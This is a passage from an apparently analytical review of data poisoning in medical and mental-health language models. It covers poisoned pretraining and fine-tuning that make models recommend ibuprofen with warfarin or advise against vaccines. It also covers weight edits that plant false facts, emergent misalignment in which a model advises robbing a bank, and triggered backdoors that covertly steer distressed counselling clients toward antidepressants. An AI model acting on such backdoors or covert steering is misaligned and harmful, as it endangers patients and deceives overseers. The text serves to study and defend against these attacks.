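2. An outsider can place that many on the web.
3. The documents survive crawling and filtering.
4. A model learns a false medical claim as readily as it learns what follows a rare trigger.
5. The claim survives the later training that turns the model into a chatbot.
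6. So an outsider with a few hundred documents can corrupt the medical advice that a commercial chatbot gives.

The evidence for a fixed number is good up to the largest sizes that Souly and colleagues tested, 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens is 58 times larger. The number also depends on the behaviour. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, used 2,500 documents in 100 billion tokens to plant a more complex triggered behaviour. In a single run, it appeared on only 1.4% of test prompts after later training. Those documents were short and totalled about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250. So neither 250 documents nor 420,000 tokens is a general threshold.

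Placing 250 documents is probably feasible, since anyone with a website can publish that many pages. But that number is hard to combine with the estimate for web comments, because the documents in the two studies differ in length. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Graf and colleagues' planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain about 3% as much poisoned text. If the amount of text matters, an attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments, which means trying some 6 million pages at a 0.13% success rate. Nobody has tested whether 250 short comments would work as well as 250 long documents.

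A false medical claim is more likely than the gibberish in the original experiment to survive the processing of web pages before training. Some developers have a language model rewrite pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues did this to poisoned pages, planted claims that one product was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, while gibberish survived in 1.2%. This supports Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that fluent false statements are hard to filter out, at least for this kind of processing.

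### Competition from true medical text

The least supported premise is that a model learns a false medical claim as readily as a rare trigger. Unlike a trigger, a false claim about a medicine competes with any true text about that medicine in the corpus. The table applies the formula for π to 250 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Its last column gives the number of documents of that length needed to make a quarter of the text on the subject false.

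| True text on the subject | False share with 250 documents | Documents needed for a false share of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| None, as with a rare trigger | 100% | Any number gives 100% |
| 100,000 tokens | 81% | About 20 |
| 3 million tokens | 12% | About 600 |
| 1 billion tokens | 0.04% | About 198,000 |

The amounts of true text are hypothetical, but they show how much the requirement depends on the subject. If the corpus grows tenfold and its mix of subjects stays the same, the true text on each subject also grows tenfold, and the attacker needs ten times as many documents to keep the same false share. The number of documents needed for a medical claim therefore grows in proportion to the corpus, whereas the number needed for a trigger stays roughly fixed. The argument is strongest for subjects with little true text, such as a new supplement or an uncommon pair of drugs. Graf and colleagues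 make a similar point about languages with little text online, where an attacker could more easily supply a large part of it.

The formula is approximate because models only roughly copy the proportions in their training text. In the experiments by Churina and colleagues, the rate of false answers rose with the share of false text in the training data but stayed below it. Individual answers also tended to flip abruptly after long stable periods, so adding a little false text could matter more at some points in training than at others.

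*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes further training of Qwen3-8B, a finished model with 8 billion parameters, on documents about 40 false facts. The belief rate was 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. An attacker's 250 documents for a single claim would fall between 100 and 500, a range where extra documents made little difference. This training used only documents about the false facts, whereas in pretraining those documents would be scattered among billions of others.

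Some evidence points the other way. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on 1,000 short false statements about each of several capital cities, and the models then preferred the false capital in 95.8 to 100% of direct comparisons. A thousand sentences is much less text than 250 long documents, and few facts are stated correctly more often than the capital of France. But the false statements were concentrated in a short round of extra training, where they made up a large part of the text.

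The models also did not consistently act on the false answer. Tian and Rizoiu tested them with a guessing game in which a fixed rule picked a capital from the model's answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. The false capital came up only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with the poisoned models than with models trained on true statements. A health chatbot might likewise repeat a false claim about warfarin when asked about it directly, yet still advise against ibuprofen when a patient who takes warfarin describes a headache. The chatbot could also make mistakes that the attacker never planted. In the game, the correct capital came up less often with the poisoned models, by as much as 26.4 points, and many of the extra wrong answers were cities that nobody had planted.

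The best evidence that poisoning without a trigger takes a fixed amount of poisoned text, rather than a fixed share of the training data, comes from Graf and colleagues' own training runs. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text with planted preferences between three pairs of brands, one of them Pfizer and Moderna, then measured how often each model favoured the planted brand in new comparisons. The models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the 65-million-parameter model, with 0.01% of its tokens poisoned, saw about 260,000 poisoned tokens. Its preference shifted by 9.5 percentage points. The 709-million-parameter model, with 0.001% poisoned, saw about 280,000, and its preference shifted by 11.1 points. The poisoned shares differ by a factor of ten, but the number of poisoned tokens and the effect are nearly the same.

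This resembles Souly and colleagues' result, and it suggests that some untriggered claims may also need only a roughly fixed amount of text. But the clean models in these runs chose the favoured brand only 52 to 55% of the time, so they had no firm preference for the planted text to overturn. A false claim about warfarin and ibuprofen would have to outweigh thousands of warnings that the model was also trained on. A claim that one painkiller brand is gentler on the stomach than another would be much closer to what Graf and colleagues tested.

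Alber and colleagues' attack on the Pile is good evidence that true medical text doesn't always outweigh false text in the training data. But they set the amount of false text as a share of the corpus, so their result doesn't show that the same number of false documents would work in a corpus many times larger.

### What is left after fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues say they did not test whether their backdoor survives realistic fine-tuning, so their 250-document result can't support the premise about later training. Graf and colleagues tested whether their planted brand preferences survived by fine-tuning every model on clean conversations. The figures below are the percentage-point increase in how often a poisoned model favoured the planted brand, compared with a clean model of the same size.

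| Model size (parameters) | Poisoning rate by tokens | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.1% | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 | 2.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 |

The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect at the highest poisoning rate, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Graf and colleagues used only 20 new comparisons for each pair of brands, so the remaining shifts of 1 to 3 points may be noise. The planted text in these runs looked like a chat between a user and an assistant, so a developer could easily filter it out. When the researchers removed the speaker labels to make the text less conspicuous, the two largest models kept almost none of the effect.

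Zhang and colleagues' planted preferences persisted through fine-tuning, even though each of their 100 comparisons had far less text supporting it than a single pair of brands had at the same poisoning rate in Graf and colleagues' runs. The two results are hard to reconcile, though differences in the fine-tuning data may partly explain them. Model size doesn't have a consistent effect either, because Hu and colleagues found that their triggered behaviour survived later training more strongly in larger models, up to the 4 billion parameters they tested. Fine-tuning weakens a planted preference more than a backdoor, possibly because fine-tuning conversations seldom contain a rare trigger but include many questions that call for balanced comparisons.

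A direct test would add the same number of false documents about one drug interaction to corpora of several sizes, leaving the true text in place. Researchers would then train a model on each corpus, fine-tune it on clean conversations and ask it about the two drugs. Running the test for both a well-documented interaction and an obscure one would show how much protection true text gives.

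## Poisoned fine-tuning data and altered medical models

Fine-tuning on bad conversations can teach a model false claims with far less text than pretraining, although fine-tuning on clean ones can weaken false claims learned in pretraining. A developer may fine-tune a medical model on only a few thousand examples. Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the Pile, but that share of a 1,000-example set would be a hundredth of one example, so experiments on fine-tuning use much larger shares, from a few per cent up to the whole set.

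Each example also teaches the model more directly than a web page does. It pairs a question x with an answer y, and the training program usually computes the loss on the answer alone:

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Pretraining on a web page teaches a model to predict a false claim about ibuprofen as one more passage of text, whereas fine-tuning on the claim teaches a chatbot to give it as the answer when a patient asks. A fine-tuning set may contain only one or two examples about a particular drug, such as warfarin. If an attacker controls those examples, only what the model learned in pretraining can counteract the false answer.

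A developer may get fine-tuning examples by paying contractors to write answers, taking notes or counselling dialogues from a clinic, downloading a dataset from a public repository, or having another language model write the answers.

### Harmful answers to real patient notes

In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used 1,200 hospital discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified records from critical-care patients. They had GPT-4 shorten the notes, then write a normal answer and a harmful answer to each of three questions about each patient: whether the patient should have a COVID-19 vaccine, which drugs to prescribe, and which tests to order. The harmful answers argued against the vaccine, prescribed ibuprofen together with warfarin, and ordered unnecessary scans.

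The researchers fine-tuned several GPT and Llama models, along with two others, on 1,000 of the notes and tested them on the remaining 200. The table gives the percentage of test patients for whom each model made a recommendation, first after training on normal answers and then after training on harmful ones. PMC-Llama is a specialised medical model.

| Model | Vaccine | Ibuprofen with warfarin | Ultrasound |
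|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5 → 20.4 | 0.5 → 60.2 | 49.5 → 97.0 |
| GPT-4 | 99.5 → 2.5 | 1.0 → 77.1 | 19.9 → 77.1 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100 → 12.9 | 5.5 → 94.5 | 36.3 → 100 |
| PMC-Llama 13B | 88.6 → 2.5 | 1.5 → 74.1 | 23.9 → 84.6 |

Before any fine-tuning, Llama-2 70B recommended the vaccine to only 8.0% of patients. Training on normal answers raised that to 86.6%, and training on harmful ones lowered it to 2.5%. Comparing the poisoned model only with the original, and not with the model trained on normal answers, would make the poisoning seem to have had very little effect.

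The models also learned to justify the bad advice, for instance by explaining how a vaccine might worsen a patient's existing illness. Yang and colleagues found that a model sometimes recommended ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease, or an MRI scan for unconscious patients with pacemakers. The poisoned models behaved much the same on 200 patient summaries from published case reports, a source not used in their training. The researchers also got harmful answers without retraining, by adding hidden instructions to the prompt.

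The fine-tuning attack by Yang and colleagues is untriggered poisoning, because the models gave harmful answers about ordinary patients. Their paper nevertheless introduces fine-tuning attacks by describing triggers.

The attack needed a large share of harmful training data. The models in the table were trained only on harmful answers. When the researchers mixed harmful and normal answers, the attack success rate rose with the harmful share. For CT scans and X-rays it levelled off at about 75%, while for the vaccine and ultrasound it kept rising. The GPT models resisted the attack somewhat better than the Llama-2 models, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one. These results don't support the idea that a handful of bad examples in a thousand would make a model advise against vaccination. Teaching a model a false answer to one narrow question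 might take fewer harmful examples, since the training set would contain little to contradict it, but Yang and colleagues didn't test that.

### Exam scores and traces in the weights

Yang and colleagues report that poisoning barely affected GPT-4o's scores on three standard sets of medical questions, which is mostly right, with two exceptions. The model poisoned against vaccination scored 69.9% on MedMCQA, compared with 73.6% for its clean counterpart, and the model poisoned on prescriptions scored 61.2% on PubMedQA, compared with 67.7%. Both gaps are at least three times their standard error, so chance probably doesn't explain them. The model that learned to order unnecessary tests did slightly better than its clean counterpart on all three sets.

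A developer would still struggle to use this as a warning, because they would have no clean version of the same model to compare with. The three clean models, each fine-tuned for a different task, scored between 61.6% and 67.7% on PubMedQA, so a score of 61.2% would hardly stand out.

The poison left a clearer trace in the weights of Llama-3.3 70B. Yang and colleagues had fine-tuned it with LoRA, a method that leaves each original weight matrix W alone and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B, whose product it adds:

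W′ = W + BA.

The largest values in A and B tended to be bigger when more of the training examples were harmful, especially in B. This is plausibly because the model has to move further from its usual behaviour to give harmful answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge, though, that nobody can tell whether a model's weights are unusually large without a clean model for comparison. Shrinking the large values cut the attack success rate for X-rays from 100% to 72%, but helped less on tasks where the attack was stronger.

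### An earlier test on breast-cancer questions

Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, had already poisoned BioGPT, an open model trained on biomedical text, on a smaller scale. They fine-tuned one version of it on 65,000 de-identified Mayo Clinic notes about breast-cancer patients. They then trained the model on answers that GPT-3.5-turbo had altered to include an inappropriate treatment. One poisoned model recommended mesna instead of loperamide, the correct answer, for a patient with diarrhoea. Mesna protects the bladder from the by-products of certain drugs.

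The planted terms appeared far more often in the poisoned models' answers than in those of the clean models. Das and colleagues also say that standard measures of text quality showed no difference between the two. Fluency scores support this, with the poisoned models doing slightly better, but a score for overlap with the correct answers fell from 1.00 to 0.73 in the version trained on Mayo Clinic notes. The test used only 44 questions and answers, which the researchers expanded to 1,936 pairs by adding synonyms.

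### Changing the model instead of its data

Das and colleagues also tried to plant false treatments by editing BioGPT's weights directly, which produced less coherent answers. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, studied this kind of tampering in more detail. Their method relies on the finding that some layers of a language model work roughly like a lookup table. A vector k represents a subject, such as insulin, and a weight matrix W turns it into a vector v = Wk that represents what the model associates with insulin. To replace v with a false association v*, an attacker needs a new matrix of the form

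W* = W + (v* − Wk)uᵀ, where uᵀk = 1.

Multiplying W* by k now gives v*. Multiplying it by any other subject k′ gives almost the same result as before the edit if uᵀk′ is close to zero, so an edit can change one fact and leave most others intact.

Han and colleagues changed a single layer, about 1.1% of a model's weights, and tested the method on 1,025 false biomedical statements, such as that insulin treats low blood sugar. After an edit, the false ending of a sentence became much more probable and the true ending less probable, even when the sentence was reworded. The model's ability to predict unrelated text stayed the same. In a further test on Llama-3 8B, editing in false statements related to US medical licensing exam questions changed 36.0% of the model's answers, though not necessarily to wrong ones. All the models tested had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

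The researchers compared these edits with fine-tuning on the same false statements, which they treat as a form of data poisoning. Editing inserted the falsehoods more reliably and with less effect on other facts. An attacker who can change the weights therefore has little reason to poison the data instead.

After data poisoning, the bad examples still exist and an investigator may find them, whereas a direct edit leaves evidence only in the model's weights, and the training data can be flawless. Han and colleagues suggest comparing a downloaded model's digital fingerprint with the official version's, but this is less useful to a hospital that downloads a version fine-tuned by someone else, because fine-tuning changes the weights anyway.

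### Bad medical advice and misbehaviour on other subjects

A model trained on bad medical advice can also start to behave badly on subjects unrelated to medicine, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They first saw it in 2025, when GPT-4o began to express hostile views after training on insecure computer code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, extended the finding to health and seven other areas.

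For each subject, GPT-4o generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each type of answer, then gave them 44 test questions and counted replies that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers caused broad misbehaviour in every subject, while training on correct answers did not. One model trained on bad car-maintenance advice told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers had slightly more effect than obviously wrong ones, and a reviewer is more likely to miss them. About ten of the 44 test questions concerned health, so part of the test was related to the medical training data.

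Wang and colleagues explain the spread in terms of the characters that a model learns to imitate during pretraining. In simplified form,

p(answer | question) = Σ p(c) p(answer | question, c),

where c is a type of speaker, such as a careful doctor or a malicious joker, and the sum runs over all types. Training could make 6,000 wrong answers more likely by changing what the model associates with each question. It could also raise the probability of the malicious joker, which makes all the wrong answers more likely at once and affects every other subject too. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that was strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misbehaviour, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced theirs. That is good evidence that the pattern is part of the cause.

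Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice seems to have a stronger effect than fine-tuning on insecure code. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found that the medical advice misaligned all 12 open models they fine-tuned on it, whereas insecure code did so in 28% of training runs. The effect was stronger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.90. They also cite an earlier experiment with medical data, in which the misalignment rate was about 42% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 0 to 9% for an 8-billion-parameter one.

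With code, a developer could usually avoid the problem by stopping training after the model had learned the task but before it misbehaved elsewhere. With medical advice, misalignment appeared when the models had made only about 39% of their progress on the task, and no stopping point avoided it while keeping 90% of what they had learned. Part of the difference comes from the test, whose questions concern harm and human safety, which reckless medical advice also involves. Seven of the 12 models got worse on a separate test of truthfulness.

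*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) kept the content of bad advice the same but changed its format, and concluded that format alone can largely change the effect. Better pretraining offers little protection. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, including one that had been pretrained on extra text about well-behaved AI.

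### How much bad advice it takes

Wang and colleagues mixed correct and subtly wrong health answers in sets of 6,000. Making 25% of the answers wrong (1,500 examples) was enough to cause mild misalignment. At 5%, the models still passed the test, but the internal pattern linked to dubious characters was already more active.

A different mixture had less effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, that showed negligible misalignment after training on data that was half bad medical advice. Both were probably much smaller than GPT-4o, and the other half of their data was ordinary chat rather than correct medical advice. Either difference could explain the result, so 25% is not a general threshold.

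In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained models on sets of 5,900 examples of bad advice about careers, cars or education. Training only on a random 5% of a set, about 295 examples, produced roughly as much misalignment as training on the whole set, while training on 1% did not. Wang and colleagues' 5% mixture contained about the same number of bad examples, 300, but also 5,700 good ones, and caused no visible misalignment. The models and subjects differ, but the comparison suggests that the share of bad advice matters more here than the number of bad examples. For backdoors, the number seems to matter more, since Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples predicted success in fine-tuning too.

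Some bad examples also do more damage than others. The misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to 60%, depending on which 5% Paulo and colleagues chose. An attacker who could identify the most influential examples would need fewer.

### Good data can hide the problem

A small amount of good data can remove most of the visible misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. When they trained it on 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Using 120 correct health answers instead reduced the rate to 0.5%. They did not repeat this with a model trained on bad medical advice, and Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest that such a model might be harder to repair.

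Adding good training data may also repair a model less completely than ordinary tests suggest. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary helpful answers and insecure code. With 20% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the usual test questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers formatted like code. Training on 10,000 good examples after the insecure code worked better, but asking for code-like answers still raised the rate about tenfold, to 0.41%.

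In another experiment, a fifth of the training set was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions, but when three of them were given a maritime or seafood theme, it gave misaligned answers between 1.4% and 8.7% of the time. In effect, the model had acquired a backdoor whose trigger nobody had chosen. Dubiński and colleagues did not test medical advice, but a medical training set could easily have the same structure if all the bad answers concerned one condition or came from one clinic.

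A developer who accidentally includes some bad advice in the fine-tuning set is unlikely to produce a broadly misaligned chatbot, such as one that recommends bank robbery, because the bad examples would normally be a small part of it. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were already slightly misaligned. The more likely harm is that the chatbot repeats the bad advice to patients.

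But a careless developer could reach 25% without noticing, for example by combining four sources of equal size, one of them an archive of unreliable forum answers. Those answers would probably share a style and focus on a few subjects, so the chatbot might do well on a general safety test but still respond badly to patients who write like the forum's users. The developer should also test it with questions that resemble those in each source.

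### Whether the attacker needs inside access

A sceptic could object that these attacks require an attacker who already has access to the model's training data or weights. In every experiment, the researchers chose the training data or changed the weights themselves. Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who fine-tunes the model and then distributes it. Someone with that much control over a hospital's chatbot could rewrite its system prompt instead, so perhaps the experiments show little more than that a model learns what it is trained to do.

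The objection works for a closed project in which a few trusted people write and check every example, but less well for medical models built from shared parts. Han and colleagues expect privacy rules to push medical users towards open models that they can run on their own computers. They describe a process in which a group downloads a model from a central repository, fine-tunes it and uploads the new version for others. Anyone along that chain can pass on an altered model without having access to the hospital that eventually uses it. Das and colleagues cite PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which a security company edited an open model to spread misinformation and put it on Hugging Face, a public repository.

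Developers also share datasets. Paulo and colleagues knew that the datasets they reused from Wang and colleagues contained bad advice, but a developer who downloads supposedly good medical answers has to check them. Using language models to write training data adds another weak point. Yang, Das, Wang and their colleagues all produced their harmful answers this way, and anyone who controls the instructions to such a model can corrupt thousands of answers by changing those instructions.

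Das and colleagues suggest that a drug company could promote a product by releasing a few documents on the web. Their experiment doesn't show this, because they put the poisoned examples directly into the training set. An outsider who contributes 1% of a fine-tuning set would also be far below the shares of poisoned data that changed models' general behaviour in the experiments by Yang and Wang and their colleagues. The danger is greater when one supplier provides the whole dataset or the finished model, because that supplier decides how much of the training data is poisoned.

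## Hidden steering in mental-health conversations

Some developers fine-tune counselling chatbots on dialogues between clients and counsellors. An attacker who altered those dialogues could train the model to steer certain clients towards a particular drug, product or belief. Each reply could sound like ordinary counselling, and the attacker wouldn't have to teach the model anything false.

### Why counselling is hard to check

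The woman on warfarin needed one fact, which a pharmacist could have looked up. No reference book contains the right reply to a man who tells a chatbot that he hasn't slept properly since his divorce. The chatbot might ask about his evenings, say that he sounds lonely or suggest a doctor, and what he writes next depends on which it chooses.

Experts don't always agree on how safe or good a chatbot's reply is. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies to invented mental-health messages on eight aspects of safety and quality. The psychiatrists had the same instructions and scoring guide. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree completely and close to 0 when one rater's scores don't help predict another's. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295,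 well below the usual minimum of 0.40. Agreement was worst on suicide and self-harm, where a bad reply can do the most harm. In interviews, the psychiatrists explained that they had rated replies with different priorities, such as safety, keeping the client engaged, or respect for the client's culture.

Three raters are too few to show how much psychiatrists disagree in general, and other studies have found better agreement. *From "Help" to Helpful* (2026) cites one in which medical professionals agreed closely about chatbots' diagnoses, and another that found robust agreement on AI counselling replies. It also describes a ceiling effect, in which competent chatbots all score near the top of the scale, so their scores differ little. This could lower the intraclass correlation even when raters nearly agree. But a ceiling effect doesn't explain why some of Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists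 consistently scored higher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

Some counselling replies are plainly wrong, such as one that encourages suicide, but for many others, testers have no agreed answer to check against.

### What steering means

Steering is a shift in where a conversation leads. Let s be a destination, such as the client asking a doctor for a particular antidepressant. The amount of steering towards s is

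P(conversation reaches s | poisoned model) − P(conversation reaches s | clean model),

where both models start from the same messages and then hold their own conversations.

Steering can be harder to detect than a false statement because it may not be visible in any single reply. It would be normal for a chatbot to mention antidepressants once to a man who can't sleep. But if it brings them up whenever he mentions work, his children or his evenings, he becomes more likely to ask for them, even if every reply is true and kind.

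### Two contributors who work together

Xia, Shang and Zhang (2026) tested whether poisoned fine-tuning data can steer counselling conversations in the preprint *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*. In their scenario, a developer collects dialogues from outside contributors. Two contributors who meet the developer's entry requirements collude, one writing the client's messages and the other the counsellor's. They cannot influence other people's dialogues or the training procedure, and they take no part when real clients use the chatbot. Their trigger is a short phrase expressing despair, which a client could easily write without knowing about the attack.

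Xia and colleagues express the attackers' goal as two conditions:

π(r* | h + trigger) / π(r* | h) ≫ 1 and D(π(· | h) ‖ π_clean(· | h)) ≈ 0.

Here h is the conversation so far, r* is a reply the attackers want, and π gives the poisoned model's probability for each possible reply. Under the first condition, adding the trigger must make r* many times more likely. The second condition uses D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and equals zero when they are identical. Under this condition, the poisoned model should answer almost exactly as a clean model would when the trigger is absent.

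The first condition compares the poisoned model only with itself. That is enough when the trigger is meaningless, because a clean model should not react to it. But a clean counselling model should also change its reply when a client expresses despair, for instance by suggesting professional help. A change after this kind of trigger is evidence of poisoning only if it is larger than the change in a clean model.

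### The three attacks

Xia and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, on each of two Chinese counselling datasets. PsyDT has 4,759 dialogues of about 18 turns each, and PsyDial has 2,382 dialogues of about 40 turns each. They added between 100 and 500 poisoned dialogues, written with the help of a language model, and tried three attacks that all steer the conversation towards medication.

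In the first attack, the model names a specific antidepressant in its first reply after the trigger. In the second, it comforts the client in one reply, raises treatment in general terms in the next, and names a drug in the third. The third attack takes place in an open conversation. Another language model plays the client for 15 turns and may hesitate or refuse, while the poisoned model keeps guiding the client towards treatment. The ranges in the table cover all four combinations of model and dataset.

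| Attack | What counts as success | Success with 100 poisoned dialogues | Success with 500 | Poisoning rate by dialogue turns, with 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | The reply names an antidepressant | 8–19% | 82–92% | 0.5–0.6% |
| Fixed sequence | All three replies do their part | 2–19% | 57–66% | 1.6–1.7% |
| Open conversation | Share of all replies that guide the client towards professional help or treatment | 28–38% | 75–93% | 7.8–8.7% |

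The success rates in different rows measure different things, so they don't show which attack is strongest. The single-reply result is the clearest, because the clean models never named an antidepressant in the same 134 test conversations. The fixed sequence worked less often, and its test assumed that the client would mostly cooperate.

The poisoning rates understate the size of the attacks because they count only the turns in which the counsellor pursues the attackers' goal, while the two contributors have to supply whole dialogues. Five hundred dialogues are equivalent to 10.5% of the clean dialogues in PsyDT and 21% of those in PsyDial. A developer would probably notice two people who had contributed that much, unless they used many accounts. Xia and colleagues assume that the developer accepts the dialogues.

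A smaller dataset would need fewer poisoned dialogues. In an English counselling dataset, 137 poisoned dialogues, the same proportion as 500 in PsyDT, gave success rates of 96%, 61% and 92% for the three attacks. This suggests that the proportion of poisoned dialogues matters more than their number, although the language and dataset also changed.

### What a clean model would have done

The measure for the open conversation has a serious weakness. It counts an attack as successful whenever the chatbot's reply guides the client towards professional assessment, counselling, psychotherapy or medication. Many clinicians would want a chatbot to tell a despairing client to see a psychologist, but that reply would count as a successful attack.

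Xia and colleagues addressed part of this problem by giving a clean model the same conversation history as the poisoned one at every turn and comparing the two replies. With 500 poisoned dialogues, the clean models guided the client towards professional help or treatment in 43 to 67% of replies, which left the poisoned models only 8 to 50 percentage points ahead. With 100 poisoned dialogues, one poisoned model was only half a percentage point ahead of its clean version.

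The difference also tended to shrink as the conversation went on. For Llama3 trained on PsyDT with 500 poisoned dialogues, it fell from 56 points over the first three turns to 5 points over the last five. For Qwen2 on the same dataset, the clean model scored 6 points higher than the poisoned one at the end.

However, these figures probably understate the steering. The histories came from conversations with the poisoned model in which treatment had often come up already, so a clean model would naturally stay on the subject. A proper test would let the clean model hold its own conversation from the first reply, because steering is a difference between whole conversations. The main results list a 0% success rate for the clean models, but that is hard to believe because they scored at least 17% in every same-history comparison. The true amount of steering probably lies between the 8 to 50 points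 and the 75 to 93% in the table.

As in the bromide case, a reply is weaker evidence of poisoning if clean models often give it too. In this experiment, an immediate recommendation of a named antidepressant would be strong evidence of poisoning, but a reply that guides the client towards professional help would be almost none, because the poisoned models were only 1.1 to 2.1 times as likely as clean models to give one.

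In all 20 combinations of model, dataset and number of poisoned dialogues, the poisoned models guided simulated clients who resisted suggestions towards treatment more often than the clean models did, averaged over all 15 turns. But the simulated clients had instructions to continue from the chatbot's last reply and not to start an unrelated topic. A real client might change the subject, close the app or ring a friend.

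No patients took part, and Xia and colleagues say their results are not evidence of how real users would respond. Both models are also far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots. Even a client persuaded by the single-reply attack would normally need a prescription, so a doctor could object.

### Ordinary quality and defences

Without the trigger, the first two attacks showed up in fewer than 0.5% of test cases, and the open-conversation attack in at most 2.3%.

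Two language models scored ordinary replies from 0 to 3 on conversation strategy, professional attitude and two kinds of empathy. Under the first two attacks, the average score rose or fell by at most 0.19 points. Under the open-conversation attack, all 20 poisoned models scored 0.02 to 0.15 points below their clean versions. A developer would be unlikely to notice a drop this small.

These scores are a rough guide to counselling quality. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) found that language-model judges broadly follow human ratings but inflate them. The inflation matters less when the same judges score both models being compared. However, the clean models trained on PsyDial averaged only 1.23 out of 3, so the counselling quality that the attack preserved was already rather poor in their case.

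Filtering the training data hardly helped. Two filters based on word lists let every poisoned dialogue through, and Qwen3Guard, a model for detecting unsafe replies, rejected 9 of 2,000. The word lists cover subjects such as violence, gambling and illegal drugs, so a kind reply that mentions an antidepressant is unlikely to match them. Xia and colleagues did not test checks on who had written the dialogues, which might work better because two contributors who mostly talk to each other look suspicious whatever they say.

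The researchers also tried three defences on a model that had already learned the backdoor, Llama3 trained on PsyDT with 500 poisoned dialogues. The table gives the attack success rate after each defence.

| Defence | One reply | Fixed sequence | Open conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 66.4% | 87.1% |
| Output filter that blocks unsafe replies (Llama Guard) | 56.7% | 50.0% | 85.7% |
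| Later training directly on pairs of safer and less safe answers | 85.1% | 66.4% | 83.0% |
| Later training with a second model that scores safety | 50.8% | 49.3% | 77.0% |

This was a weak test of the two kinds of later training, because both used general safety examples in English while the counselling was in Chinese. The last column is also hard to interpret, because the clean version of this model guided clients towards professional help or treatment in about 60% of replies to the same histories. A defence that cut the rate to zero would also have stopped the chatbot from referring desperate clients for help.

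### Triggers made of emotional language

*GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a range of emotional expressions as the trigger instead of one phrase. The attacker poisons preference data by adding angry phrases to some violent requests and marking the harmful answer as the better one. The trained model should then help with a violent request when the user sounds angry, and behave normally otherwise.

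The researchers used a language model to write over 5,000 angry phrases and chose representative ones for the poisoned examples. They tested the trained models on angry phrases that had not appeared in training. With 1% of the preference examples poisoned, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 71.7% of violent requests containing such phrases. A version trained to respond to a single rare word instead of anger gave harmful answers to 47.8% of these requests, so the angry trigger probably accounts for only about 24 of the 71.7 percentage points. Fearful phrases also worked as triggers in two smaller models.

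In a later preprint, *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used an emotional style, such as hostile or humble, as the trigger instead of a set phrase. They rewrote ordinary instructions in that style while keeping the meaning. With about 1% of the fine-tuning examples poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 98% of the time on their four main models, which had about 7 billion parameters each. The backdoor seems to exploit something models already represent. Even in an unpoisoned model, emotional and neutral versions of a text produced different internal activity, and removing the emotion largely reversed the difference. The tasks were general instructions and text classification, not counselling.

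### Could ordinary distress set off a trigger?

None of these experiments involved real people in distress, so we can only infer how the backdoors would respond to them. The backdoor in Xia and colleagues' experiment would probably respond to an ordinary client, because its trigger is a phrase a despairing person might write. Two other expressions of despair also worked as triggers, but the researchers trained a separate model for each, so the results don't show that a model trained on one phrase would react to another. Liu and colleagues' findings make it plausible that an attacker could build a backdoor that responds to a despairing tone in any wording, but they didn't test despair.

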